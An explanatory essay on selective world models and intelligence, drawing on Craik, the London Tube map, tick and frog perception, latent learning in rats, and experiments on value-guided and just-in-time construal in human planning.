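# Do minds model only what matters to them, and is that enough for intelligence?

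## What does it mean to model only what matters?

A world model is an internal structure that represents part of an agent's surroundings and that the agent can use to predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. An agent is anything that senses and acts, whether an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have used the idea of a world model for decades, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The paper's own definition is that a world model compresses the way the physical world changes from state to state, because nobody has the computing power to copy the world.

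Every world model leaves things out. A selective model includes or refines what bears on the agent's goals and leaves out or blurs the rest. Experiments can test whether the models in actual minds follow this pattern. Whether an agent with such a model can count as intelligent is a separate question, but evidence about one question is often presented as evidence about the other.

### A small-scale model in the head

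The modern form of the idea comes from *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), by the psychologist Kenneth Craik. Craik began by breaking prediction into three steps. A person first translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, then reasons from those symbols to new ones. Finally, the person translates the new symbols back into events, either by building what the reasoning described or by recognising that the predicted event has happened. An engineer can use these steps to learn whether a bridge will carry a train without building the bridge and sending a train across.

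Craik thought that some machines already did this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rose and fell as the water would at a given place. The device looked nothing like the sea, but Craik considered it a model because it shared the tide's "relation-structure", meaning that it worked in the same way as the tide "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". That qualification allows a model to be accurate in a few respects and useless in all the others. Craik accepted that a model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates, either by showing properties that the original lacks or by lacking properties that the original has.

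Craik then suggested that the brain contains a model of this kind. An organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose. Animals would do this on a more restricted scale, by representing a danger before it came, whereas a creature without a model would have to get hurt repeatedly. This was a hypothesis, and Craik called the physiological evidence for it scanty.

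A simple sensory response needs no model of this kind. Light falls on an eye and a muscle contracts, and nothing in between represents an event that has not happened yet. The psychologist Edward Tolman's "cognitive maps" of 1948 are models of this kind. *Business World Model* (2026) recounts that the theory treated them as hidden structures that support generalisation and planning, not merely as reactions to stimuli.

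A policy, the rule an agent uses to choose an action given its situation and goal, is harder to tell apart from a model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the task g and the history h of what the agent has observed and done. A forward model, the simplest kind of world model, has the form p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment's next state will be s′ if its present state is s and the agent does a. The forward model predicts the consequence of an action rather than choosing one, and its formula does not include the goal. The distinction is less clear in working systems because, as Zhu notes, a good policy often has to capture relevant facts about the environment implicitly.

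### The Underground map

The map of the London Underground illustrates these distinctions. Early versions followed the true course of the lines and became sprawling and hard to read as the network grew. In 1933 a diagram by the draughtsman Harry Beck replaced them. According to London Museum's *How Harry Beck revolutionised the Tube map*, Beck gave up geographical accuracy to make the connections between lines clear. He drew the lines horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees, and showed the crowded centre at a much larger scale.

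The London Tube map is a poor picture of the city. *Mind the Map!* (Guo, 2010) reports a test in which the map captured only about four percent of the variation in the stations' true spatial relations. For example, it shows Notting Hill Gate west of Paddington, when the station is actually to the south. But the map correctly shows the order of the stations and where lines meet, and a passenger deciding which train to take needs little else.

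That passenger could also manage with a policy, such as a list of directions for every pair of stations, although for more than 300 stations the list would need about 90,000 entries. If a line closed, any directions that used it would be useless, but a passenger with the map could still find another route and count the stops before leaving home.

The Underground map is a limited picture of what goes on in a mind because it needs someone to use it. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a ranking of models by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, which runs from a look-up table of stored answers, through a map and an orrery (a mechanical solar system with moving planets), to a full simulator. The Underground map ranks low because nothing in it moves, so the passenger has to follow a line with a finger. A brain has no passenger inside it, and Mitchell thinks that what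 takes the user's place there is still poorly understood.

### Gaps, errors and contradictions

The simplest way a model can be imperfect is by leaving something out. The Underground map omits the streets, which matters to walkers but not to train passengers. In *New Tube map launched to help get Londoners walking*, Transport for London (TfL), which runs the network, gave walking times of 4 minutes from Leicester Square to Covent Garden and 12 from King's Cross to Euston. You can't tell from Beck's diagram that the second walk takes three times as long. TfL publishes another map for walkers, *Walking between stations on the same line* (2025), which shows the times in minutes.

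Grain is how fine a model's distinctions are. Coarse grain is a milder kind of omission, in which a model includes a thing but leaves out differences within it. The Tube map marks Victoria and Oxford Circus with a simple dot, the symbol for an easy change of trains, although both stations are crowded and changing there is difficult. Guo estimated that the dots might lead about 960 extra passengers to change at Victoria on a typical weekday, and 516 at Oxford Circus. Craik had recognized that a symbol that stands for two distinct kinds of thing is liable to mislead.

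A model distorts when it represents something wrongly. Beck's map spaces stations at regular intervals, which The Independent's *Great Works* calls "very misleading for judging true distances". If Beck never meant the lengths to mean anything, the map omits distance rather than distorting it, but passengers seem to read the lengths anyway. Guo fitted a statistical model of route choice to 18,894 trips from surveys between 1998 and 2005 to compare the influence of a route's length on the map with that of its real travel time. Passengers were about 0.42 percent less likely to choose a route if it was ten percent longer on the map, and about 0.19 percent less likely if it took ten percent more time. Even among people who rode at least five days a week, map length counted 1.69 times as much as travel time. Both effects are small, and the surveys recorded only the routes that people took, so Guo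 had to reconstruct the alternatives they might have considered. Still, whether a model harmlessly omits something or gets it wrong seems to depend partly on what the user reads into the model.

Incoherence is another kind of fault, in which parts of a model contradict each other. Beck's design is coherent, but suppose someone added an enlarged inset of the centre that placed Holborn between Leicester Square and Covent Garden. The main diagram correctly places Covent Garden between Leicester Square and Holborn. A passenger riding from Leicester Square to Covent Garden should then get off at the first stop according to the main diagram but at the second according to the inset, and no railway could match both.

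A map with the wrong order throughout would be false, but it would describe a possible railway, and everyone who used it would make the same prediction. With the incoherent map, the prediction depends on where the passenger looks. Craik described this kind of inconsistency abstractly (A = B, B = C, but A ≠ C) and supposed that in a nervous system such patterns would clash and could not all stay active together. Nothing forces them to clash on a printed map, and someone who used only the main diagram would travel for years without noticing the inconsistency.

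### What counts as intelligence

In a sense broad enough to cover animals and machines, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They stress environments that nobody could fully anticipate, so skill in one fixed, familiar setting counts for little. Intelligence defined this way is a matter of degree. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works inside, so it leaves open whether intelligence requires a world model.

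Legg and Hutter expected objections to their definition of intelligence, and some of the definitions they collected in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) conflict with it. One defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, and another as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter thought that adding resource limits to the definition was superfluous or wrong. This disagreement matters for selective models because an agent with unlimited memory and time would have little reason to leave anything out. If intelligence by definition includes coping with limited resources, then choosing well what to leave out is part of intelligence, whereas on Legg and Hutter's view it is only a means to it.

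Other authors require more than success. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses three cases from philosophy to argue that human-level understanding includes things a world model cannot capture, though it does not deny that AI systems might come to understand in some other way. Another proposed requirement is that an intelligent agent have a stake in the outcome, so that events can go well or badly for the agent itself.

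### Three claims

The descriptive claim is that minds model only what matters to them. For animals, this idea comes mainly from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in a world made up of what it can sense and act on. The claim can easily become almost true by definition. For example, one definition of a world model in Mitchell's collection requires causal structure only "as far as is necessitated by the tasks an agent needs to perform". Testing the claim requires saying beforehand what matters to the agent, such as its survival or its current task, and then looking for things it models that don't matter in that sense.

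The negative claim is that a mind with a partial or otherwise imperfect model can still be intelligent. The sufficiency claim is stronger, holding that modelling only what is relevant to its goals is enough to make a mind intelligent.

The negative claim does not follow from the descriptive claim alone. Even if every creature with a mind modelled only what matters to it, a sceptic could answer that none of these creatures is intelligent. The inference also needs the premise that some of them are, which most people would grant for human beings. But the evidence has to be about the same minds we accept as intelligent. A study of selective perception in insects supports the negative claim only for someone who already counts insects as intelligent. The evidence also has to concern the same kind of imperfection as the conclusion. If people's models leave out some things and represent others coarsely,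 then intelligence is compatible with those imperfections, but this does not show whether it is compatible with a model whose parts contradict each other.

The sufficiency claim also does not follow from the negative claim. If a partial model does not rule out intelligence, an agent with such a model could be intelligent, but selective modelling is enough only if every agent with a selective model is intelligent. Beck's map is an excellent selective model, yet it cannot achieve any goals by itself. A passenger can use it to do one sort of task well. However, a model trimmed to one task loses much of its value when the goal changes, as when the passenger decides to walk. A defender of the sufficiency claim therefore has to specify how wide a range of goals the model serves and what else the agent needs in order to use it, starting with some way of choosing actions.

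### The argument from imperfect models

Gary Marcus and other critics of large language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text, have argued against the intelligence of these systems on the ground that their world models are defective. In its bare form the argument has three premises:

1. Genuine intelligence requires a world model that is reasonably complete, accurate and coherent.
2. The system in question has no such model. What it has is missing, partial, wrong or incoherent.
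3. Whatever the system does well, it does by other means, such as memorised answers or rules of thumb, and success of that kind is not intelligence.

It follows that the system is not genuinely intelligent, however well it performs.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that prominent AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, hold something like the first premise. They think world models are essential to truly smart systems, although requiring a world model is a weaker demand than requiring a complete one. To support the second premise, critics can cite the "bags of heuristics" described in the same article, which are disconnected rules that approximate the right response case by case, and some of which may contradict each other. An example from Mitchell shows the appeal of the third premise. A neural network learned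 to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant and did well on the kind of photographs it had trained on, but its developers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler.

A critic might say that a system's model is missing, partial, wrong or incoherent, and each criticism needs a different version of the first premise. If the critic has found contradictions in the model, the premise can be that intelligence requires coherence, but if they have found only gaps, it has to be that intelligence requires a nearly complete model.

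## Do animals represent only what bears on their survival?

The tick is the best-known example of an animal that perceives only what matters to it. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, von Uexküll (1934) used *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for environment, to mean everything an animal perceives and does. An animal's Umwelt is part of the wider surroundings that a human observer sees around it. Von Uexküll compared the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake, because it picks out the smell of butyric acid from everything in a forest clearing.

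### The tick

Uexküll's tick is a mated female that needs one meal of mammal blood before she lays her eggs and dies. She is blind and deaf, but her skin is sensitive to light. In another translation of the same book, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, this sensitivity guides her up to the tip of a twig, where she waits. Then:

1. A mammal passes below. Its skin glands give off butyric acid, and the smell makes the tick let go and fall.
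2. She lands on hair. The touch of the hair replaces the smell as her cue, and she starts running about.
3. She reaches a bare patch of skin. Its warmth replaces the touch, and she bores in.

Each of the tick's actions brings about the next cue, which cancels the old one. Uexküll called each loop of perceiving and acting a functional cycle. He told the story twice, with the last two cues in a different order. In the other version, the tick notices the warmth on landing and then has to find a hairless spot. If she lands on something cold, she climbs back up and waits again. Experimenters had also found that a tick that pierces an artificial membrane will drink any liquid of the right temperature, so Uexküll concluded that ticks have no sense of taste.

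A mammal's body affects its surroundings in hundreds of ways, but in Uexküll's account only three of them reach the tick. He considered this poverty an advantage because it makes the tick's behaviour reliable, and wrote that "certainty is more important than riches". He also reported that the Zoological Institute in Rostock had kept unfed ticks alive for eighteen years. He assumed they waited in a sleep-like state until butyric acid woke them.

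Biologists have since confirmed some of this account and corrected much of it. Butyric acid attracts at least one tick species. *Chemosensory and Behavioural Responses of Ixodes scapularis to Natural Products* (Faraone, Light and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 16 female blacklegged ticks climbed a Y-shaped wire with butyric acid at the end of one arm. Twelve went towards the acid, three went the other way and one made no choice. But seven other host-related chemicals also produced a clear electrical response in the ticks. The paper also describes taste organs on the ticks' mouthparts, which counts against Uexküll's conclusion about taste.

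Tick larvae seem to respond to a combination of chemicals, and a single one may not be enough under natural conditions. Osterkamp, Wahl and colleagues (1999), in *Host-odour recognition in two tick species*, found that individual chemicals aroused the larvae only at higher levels than in the smell of cattle. A blend of 37 chemicals worked as well as the natural smell, even when the amount of each was too small to work alone, and seven of the 37 accounted for the effect.

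*Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks* describes ticks that wait in ambush and cling to passing animals after sensing carbon dioxide, odours, body heat, infrared radiation or vibration. They don't usually drop on their hosts. The role of heat varies by species. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, report that two species can locate a person from several metres away by radiant heat. In *Behavior of Nymphs and Adults of the Black-Legged Tick Ixodes scapularis*, lone star ticks walked towards a heated element, but blacklegged ticks showed no preference for it. The common European tick *Ixodes ricinus* also responds to light and moisture. According to *CO2 flagging*, it can use nightfall as a signal to move, when it is less likely to dry out, and it tends to walk towards the smell of skin only if the air is wet enough.

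The list of cues is longer than Uexküll's, and the effect of one cue can depend on another. Still, every cue on it bears on finding blood or not drying out, as the descriptive claim predicts. But this is weak evidence that ticks respond only to what matters to them, because these researchers tried stimuli they had reason to think mattered to ticks. Such experiments are unlikely to reveal a sensitivity to something useless.

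### The frog

Uexküll had to infer what went on inside the animal from its behaviour. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded part of it directly. Earlier physiologists had studied the frog's retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, with small spots of light. Lettvin's group thought spots might be the wrong stimulus if the eye was picking out shapes and movements, so they tried stimuli ranging from geometrical figures to things a frog would eat or flee from.

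The experimenters opened a small flap of bone in a leopard frog and slid a fine metal electrode into the optic nerve, or into the part of the brain where the nerve's fibres end. One of the frog's eyes faced the inside of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. The experimenters used a larger magnet outside the hemisphere to move small objects on magnets across its inner surface while they recorded the firing of the fibres.

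Each fibre responds to events in one patch of the frog's view. Lettvin and colleagues sorted the fibres into four main classes. (For scale, a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.)

| Class | Width of the patch | What makes the fibre fire |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | About 2° | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, that enters the patch; firing continues if the edge stops there |
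| Convexity | Somewhat larger, about 7° in one example | A small dark object with a curved or pointed edge that moves against the background; firing continues if it stops inside the patch |
| Moving edge | About 12° | Any visible edge, but only while it moves |
| Dimming | About 15° | A fall in brightness, such as a shadow or a large dark object |

A small remaining group of fibres fired faster the darker it was over a wide area. The four main classes hardly depended on the general level of light, and most of their responses changed little when the experimenters dimmed the lamp about 300-fold.

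The convexity fibres interested the group most. A fibre stayed silent if a dark square wider than the patch entered it side first, but fired well if the square entered corner first. It did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's viewpoint, in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

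This fits how frogs behave, since they will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move and leap at almost any small thing that does. However, the recordings don't support the popular claim that a frog's eye picks up only bugs and shadows. The contrast fibres fire at a sharp edge of any shape, and keep firing when the edge is still. Together with the convexity fibres, they outnumber the other two classes thirty to one. *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog* also calls the group's account incomplete because it covered neither colour nor shading.

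Frogs also use what they see of stationary objects. In *Two Visual Systems in the Frog* (1973), David Ingle studied frogs whose optic nerve fibres had regrown into the wrong side of the brain. The frogs snapped at the mirror image of the prey's location, but they still jumped correctly around a stationary barrier. This is consistent with the claim that animals represent only what bears on their survival, since barriers bear on a frog's survival, but it shows how easily an observer can overlook things that matter to an animal.

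### Affordances and narcissistic senses

The psychologist James Gibson proposed more generally, in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), that animals perceive affordances, the actions that their surroundings make possible for them. A pond's surface can support a water strider but not a dog, so what it affords depends on the animal as well as the pond. In *Perceiving Affordances* (1984), William Warren asked short and tall men which stairs they could climb without using their hands. Both groups put the limit at a step height of about 88 percent of their own leg length.

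Gibson thought that an object's affordances stay the same when an animal's needs change. A letterbox affords posting a letter even to someone with nothing to post, although that person may not notice the affordance. He also thought that an animal can perceive affordances without an inner model, because the light reaching a moving eye carries enough information. His theory therefore supports the idea that perception is about what an animal can do, but contradicts the idea that perception depends on a selective model.

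The philosopher Kathleen Akins argued in *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996) against treating the senses as neutral instruments, which give the same reading whenever the world is in the same condition. Her main counterexample is the sense of temperature. Human skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, in proportions that vary across the body. Their firing depends on the skin's current temperature, the temperature it started from, and how fast it is warming or cooling. That is why the same bowl of water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to a hand that has been in a hot bath.

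This system measures temperature poorly, but it is good at warning the body of heat and cold that could damage it. Akins called such senses narcissistic because they register roughly how a stimulus affects the animal, and their signals need not match any single property of the outside world. (Enactivist philosophers go further and tie all meaning to the organism's effort to stay alive.) Akins still thought that animals can represent objects, but she found it puzzling how they do so with narcissistic senses. She thought philosophers had missed this puzzle by assuming that the senses simply detect what is there.

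### What gets in and what is inside

The tick, the frog's optic nerve and the temperature sense are evidence about filters. A filter determines which differences in the surroundings affect the animal. But the descriptive claim that minds model only what matters to them is about models, which have to predict something.

The tick may have a very narrow filter and no model. If the smell makes her let go and the touch of hair makes her run, she needs only a policy linking each cue to an action, and never has to represent or anticipate a mammal. Uexküll knew that a physiologist would describe the tick as three reflexes in a row. He replied that this left out the real problem of why only these three effects of the mammal counted. That is a good question, but it is about the filter. The frog's convexity fibres come a little closer to a model because they keep firing when an object stops. Lettvin's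 group described this as the fibre remembering the object. But a tenth of a second of darkness erases the memory, and the firing doesn't predict where the object will go next.

An animal that perceives only a few features of its surroundings can also store knowledge of things it isn't sensing. Uexküll's own book has examples. If someone moves a beehive two metres while most of the bees are out, the returning bees gather where the entrance used to be and take about five minutes to change course for the hive. Limpets graze over the rock at high tide and return to their own hollows as the water falls, not always by the same path. Uexküll thought their eyes were far too primitive to guide them, and could only suppose that they had some kind of compass.

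Neither case proves that the animal has a rich model, but both show that knowing what an animal's senses respond to is not enough to know what it has stored. To test whether animals model only what matters to them, an experimenter has to give an animal the chance to learn something it has no use for yet, then check whether it did.

### Rats that learned the maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran this kind of test in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). Hungry rats ran a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions once a day for 17 days, and the experimenters counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. These errors fell steadily in one group that found food at the end every day, but only a little in another that never found food there.

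One group of rats found no food in the maze until day 11, and found it every day after that. Through the day 11 run, these rats made about as many errors as rats that never got food. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, they made about as few as rats that had always found food. If they had only begun to learn the maze when food appeared, their errors should have fallen as gradually as those of the rats that had always found food. Tolman and Honzik inferred that the rats had been learning the layout for ten days without showing it, and called this latent learning. When another group stopped finding food on day 11, its errors rose, which suggests that errors depended on how much the rats wanted to reach the end as well as how well they knew the way.

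Critics pointed out that "without reward" was too strong. The experimenters lifted each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, and leaving may itself have been rewarding. This could explain why the unfed rats improved at all. It doesn't easily explain the sudden drop on day 12, because escape had been available all along and only the food was new. The rats were also hungry, so learning their way around might have been part of looking for food.

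Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt trained rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty in a simple Y maze, with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. When they later made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty, the rats tended to choose the right arm for their new need. But in a 1946 experiment, they trained rats that were thirsty throughout. These rats had seen the food many times on their way to drink, yet when they became hungry they kept going to the water side. Tolman thought that a strong need could narrow an animal's cognitive map. On this evidence, a pressing need does make learning selective, and learning becomes less selective when the need is weaker.

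### Maps in the hippocampus

Brain recordings later helped explain latent learning. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fired when the animal was in a particular place. In *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978), O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued that these place cells form a map, and that novelty drives an animal to explore and build it even without reward.

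Anoopum Gupta and colleagues, in *Hippocampal Replay Is Not a Simple Function of Experience* (2010), recorded place cells while rats paused in a maze. The cells sometimes fired in rapid sequences that traced a path through the maze. Some sequences followed routes the rat had not run recently, and a few joined parts of the maze into a path it had never taken, which a stored list of rewarded routes would not contain.

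Goals still affect these maps. Stig Hollup and colleagues (2001) trained rats to find a hidden platform in a ring-shaped pool. They found that place cells covered the whole ring, but more of them fired around the platform than elsewhere. The rats seem to have mapped the whole ring, with more detail near the goal.

Mice will also explore for hours without any reward. Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Mice in a Labyrinth Show Rapid Learning, Sudden Insight, and Efficient Exploration* (2021), gave mice free access to a dark branching maze with 64 dead ends. Thirsty mice could get water at one dead end, and learned the route to it after about ten rewards. Other mice weren't thirsty and had no reward in the maze, but they also kept going back in and covered it efficiently. Simple local rules about which way to turn explained most of the exploring, so a mouse could search the maze thoroughly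 without storing its layout. Latent learning is better evidence that animals store a map, because the rats later used what they had learned.

### Is everything relevant in the end?

Somebody defending the descriptive claim could reply that the layout of the maze mattered to the rat all along. Knowing the layout served no goal that the rat had on day 5, but natural selection may well have favoured latent learning, because a rat that already knows its surroundings can find food when it gets hungry and a way out when a predator appears.

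The reply is plausible, but it again risks making the claim true by definition. Almost any fact about an animal's surroundings could serve some goal the animal might one day have, so no experiment could show that an animal had stored something irrelevant. If "what matters" means the goal an animal has at the time, the claim is testable, and latent learning is strong evidence against it.

A more useful, intermediate version of the claim holds that animals readily learn the kinds of facts that helped their ancestors survive, and learn other kinds poorly or not at all. This version could be proved wrong by experiment, and John Garcia and Robert Koelling ran such a test in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966). Their rats drank flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Some of the rats later became ill, and others got an electric shock. The rats that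 had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. In the wild, bad food causes illness and flashes of light don't, so this selective learning fits the rats' way of life.

The evidence suggests that animals tend to represent what bears on their survival. They learn some things much more easily than others, and hold more detail about places that matter to them now. But they also store general knowledge, such as the layout of a place, before they have any use for it.

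### Beetles on bottles

Selective perception works as long as the surroundings stay roughly as they were when it evolved. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, 1983) describes a case in which the surroundings changed. In Western Australia, male jewel beetles of the species *Julodimorpha bakewelli* tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and shiny, with small pits in their wing cases. The bottles were also brown and shiny, and had rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light in a similar way.

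Gwynne and Rentz put four beer bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of them had attracted male beetles. A discarded wine bottle of a different shade of brown had attracted none, so the males weren't simply approaching any glass. Donald Hoffman has since used the beetles to argue that perception hides reality, but the case also has a more modest explanation. A male that responds to colour, shine and texture ignores everything else that distinguishes a female from a bottle. This did him little harm while nothing else in the landscape looked like a very large female, but after people began throwing bottles out of cars, it led him to mount bottles. The males did not readily give up, and Gwynne and Rentz watched one stay on his bottle while ants bit at his genitals.

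## How do people choose what to leave out when they plan?

People can change what they attend to from one task to the next, unlike a male jewel beetle, which can't choose which features of a female it responds to. A chess player who has to rescue a knight may think only about the few pieces that threaten it. Psychologists call the simplified version of a problem that a person uses while planning a construal. Older theories of planning mostly assumed that people represent the whole task and save effort by considering only some sequences of actions, for example by looking just a few moves ahead. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed that people also simplify the task itself and choose the simplification by its value, which they called value-guided construal.

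### The value of a construal

The theory describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, a utility for each state, and a transition function, which gives the probabilities with which each action leads from each state to each other state. In a maze, the states are positions, the actions are moves, and every step costs 1 until the planner reaches the goal. Each obstacle contributes a cause-effect relationship, φ: anyone who tries to enter its squares stays put. A construal c is a subset of these relationships, and multiplying them together gives its transition function:

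P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φ_i(s′ | s, a), for every φ_i in c

The imagined route can run straight through an obstacle unless the construal includes it. A construed maze can be imperfect only by leaving obstacles out, because the ones it includes are always in the right place.

A plan that works in the construal may fail in reality. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to pull a coffee table across a living room without considering the couch, and then backs into it. The theory therefore judges each plan by what happens when the person follows it in the real task:

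VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here VOR is the value of the representation, π_c is the best plan for the construal, U(π_c) is that plan's utility in the real task, and C(c) is the number of relationships in the construal. The construal can be very unlike the world as long as the plan works. This idea is related to what machine-learning researchers call value equivalence.

Finding the best construal takes two searches, one inside the other. The inner search finds the best plan for a given construal, and the outer search compares construals by the value of their plans. Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, each costing 1 to represent, and only two of them affect the best route. With invented numbers:

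| Obstacles represented | Steps in the real maze | Cost of representing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 12 | 7 | −19 |
| The two relevant ones | 12 | 2 | −14 |
| None | 20 (expected) | 0 | −20 |

The planner should represent the two relevant obstacles. Representing a third would take effort equivalent to one step and save no steps, while a planner who ignored all the obstacles would set off on a short route and keep bumping into them. But if representing each obstacle took effort equivalent to more than four steps, ignoring them all would be better than representing two, because the effort would exceed the eight steps saved.

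A construal can include or leave out each obstacle, so seven obstacles allow 2⁷ = 128 construals. A planner who compared them all would search for a plan 128 times to avoid holding five extra obstacles in mind. Twenty obstacles would allow more than a million construals. Ho and colleagues used a computer to compare every construal, but only to work out what an ideal planner would represent. They left open how people might find a good construal with less work.

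### What people noticed in the mazes

In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes, each an 11-by-11 grid with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale, which was then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ho and colleagues grouped the 84 obstacles by whether the theory gave them a better than even chance of being in the construal, then by whether average awareness was above the midpoint. The two groupings agreed far more than expected by chance, with an effect size (w) of 0.52, which is large by convention. When the theory's prediction for an obstacle rose by one standard deviation, awareness rose by 0.133. Awareness rose by 0.115 for the same increase among another 162 people, who had to plan ahead because the obstacles vanished after their first move.

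In the first experiment, distance from the route predicted awareness of an obstacle better than the theory did, although the theory still explained something that distance did not. People might simply have remembered whatever was near their route, so Ho and colleagues designed four mazes with "critical" obstacles, which were far from the best route but mattered to the choice of route, for instance by closing off an alternative. Half of the 156 people in this experiment took a memory test in which they saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. When the theory's prediction rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a right answer nearly doubled (a coefficient of 0.648, read on the usual logistic scale). People remembered relevant obstacles far from the route better than irrelevant ones close to it.

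Two other groups took the same memory test without having planned. One group of 88 looked at the mazes as patterns, for as long as the planners had, while waiting for a red dot. The other, of 80, followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a planner's route. When Ho and colleagues controlled for what these groups remembered, the coefficient for accuracy fell only to 0.58, but the one for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039. Looking and moving seem to explain much of the planners' confidence but little of their accuracy.

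In the last version of the task, the obstacles stayed hidden until a participant moved the mouse over them. Ho and colleagues tested 167 people on the original mazes and 179 on the critical ones, and both groups tended to uncover the obstacles that the theory rated as relevant (coefficients of 0.704 and 0.802). The researchers also compared the theory with ten other predictors, including several distances and the obstacles that standard search algorithms would run into. On all nine measures, removing the theory from the combined statistical model reduced its fit the most or second most.

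### Attention spills over

Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, found that people give an irrelevant obstacle extra attention when it stands beside a relevant one. This shouldn't happen if people balance simplicity and usefulness optimally, as Ho and colleagues concluded. Da Silva Castanheira's team reanalysed the first two maze experiments and ran a new one, in which 35 people studied each maze for six seconds. They used an eye tracker to check that participants kept looking at the centre, so any shifts of attention had to happen without eye movements.

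The analysis predicted a person's awareness of each obstacle from their awareness of the others, ranked by distance from it. In the data from the first experiment, the two nearest obstacles had weights of 0.26 and 0.29, and the two furthest −0.13 each. Someone who was very aware of one obstacle tended to be more aware of nearby obstacles and less aware of distant ones. The pattern remained after the researchers removed what value-guided construal could explain, and it disappeared when they shuffled the distances. In the new experiment, the weights ranged from 0.19 for the nearest obstacle to −0.29 for the furthest.

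The spillover was strong in some people and almost absent in others. People with more of it also had sparser construals, meaning they reported high awareness of a few obstacles and very little of the rest. The correlations in the three datasets were −0.35, −0.49 and −0.51, which are negative because stronger spillover shows up as a steeper fall in the weights with distance. Both measures come from the same ratings, so some of the link could be an artefact. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues therefore measured spillover in one set of mazes and sparsity in another, and still found correlations of −0.48 and −0.42. Quirks of particular mazes are therefore unlikely to explain the link, but some people's general habit of using the ends of a rating scale might still contribute.

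They then added a spotlight to the theory, which averages an obstacle's original probability with the mean probability of its neighbours within three squares. An irrelevant obstacle with a probability of 0.1 rises to 0.5 if its only neighbour is a relevant one with 0.9. This version fitted all three datasets better, but in the new experiment the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. When the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side, people could ignore the other half of the maze, and their reports were already closer to the original theory's predictions.

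The spillover doesn't seem to have hurt performance much. Participants in the new experiment solved 95 percent of the mazes within 20 seconds by a near-optimal route, and they were faster on trials where their reports departed further from the theory's predictions. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found this surprising, and suspect that some layouts suit human attention in ways the theory doesn't capture. The mazes may also have been too easy for a poor construal to matter. Or the theory may be wrong about effort, since it includes a penalty for every obstacle a person represents but none for screening one out. If screening is hard work, representing a neighbouring obstacle or two could be more efficient.

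### Building the model along the way

The search through 128 construals has a deeper problem than its length. As Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out, the exact value of a construal depends on how its plan would do in the full task. Finding the best construal therefore takes more work than including everything from the start. They propose that people never compare construals at all. In their just-in-time model, the planner begins with only the dot, the goal and the central cross, and then repeats three steps:

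1. Imagine the next move along the current route.
2. Look at that part of the maze to see whether anything is in the way.
3. If something is, add it to the construal and find a new route. Obstacles that haven't come up for a while may drop out of memory.

This works because the maze is still in view, so the planner can use it as an external memory and look things up as needed. The resulting construals contain fewer obstacles on average than the supposedly optimal ones, because a planner who happens to start on a clear route never has to find out what blocks the others.

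In the one memory experiment that Chen and colleagues singled out, the two theories predicted memory for obstacles about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for the just-in-time model and 0.93 for value-guided construal. But the just-in-time model was much better at predicting which hidden obstacles people would uncover. Its correlations in the two experiments were 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

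A physics task distinguished the theories more clearly. Participants saw a ball above an array of bumpers, predicted which of five buckets it would fall into, and then took a memory test. The ball was certain to hit some bumpers, but these didn't affect which bucket it landed in. Other bumpers had a big effect on where it landed, but the ball hit them only about half the time. Value-guided construal predicts that people will forget the first kind and remember the second. Participants did the opposite, and the theory's predictions correlated with their memory at −0.65, compared with 0.84 for the just-in-time model.

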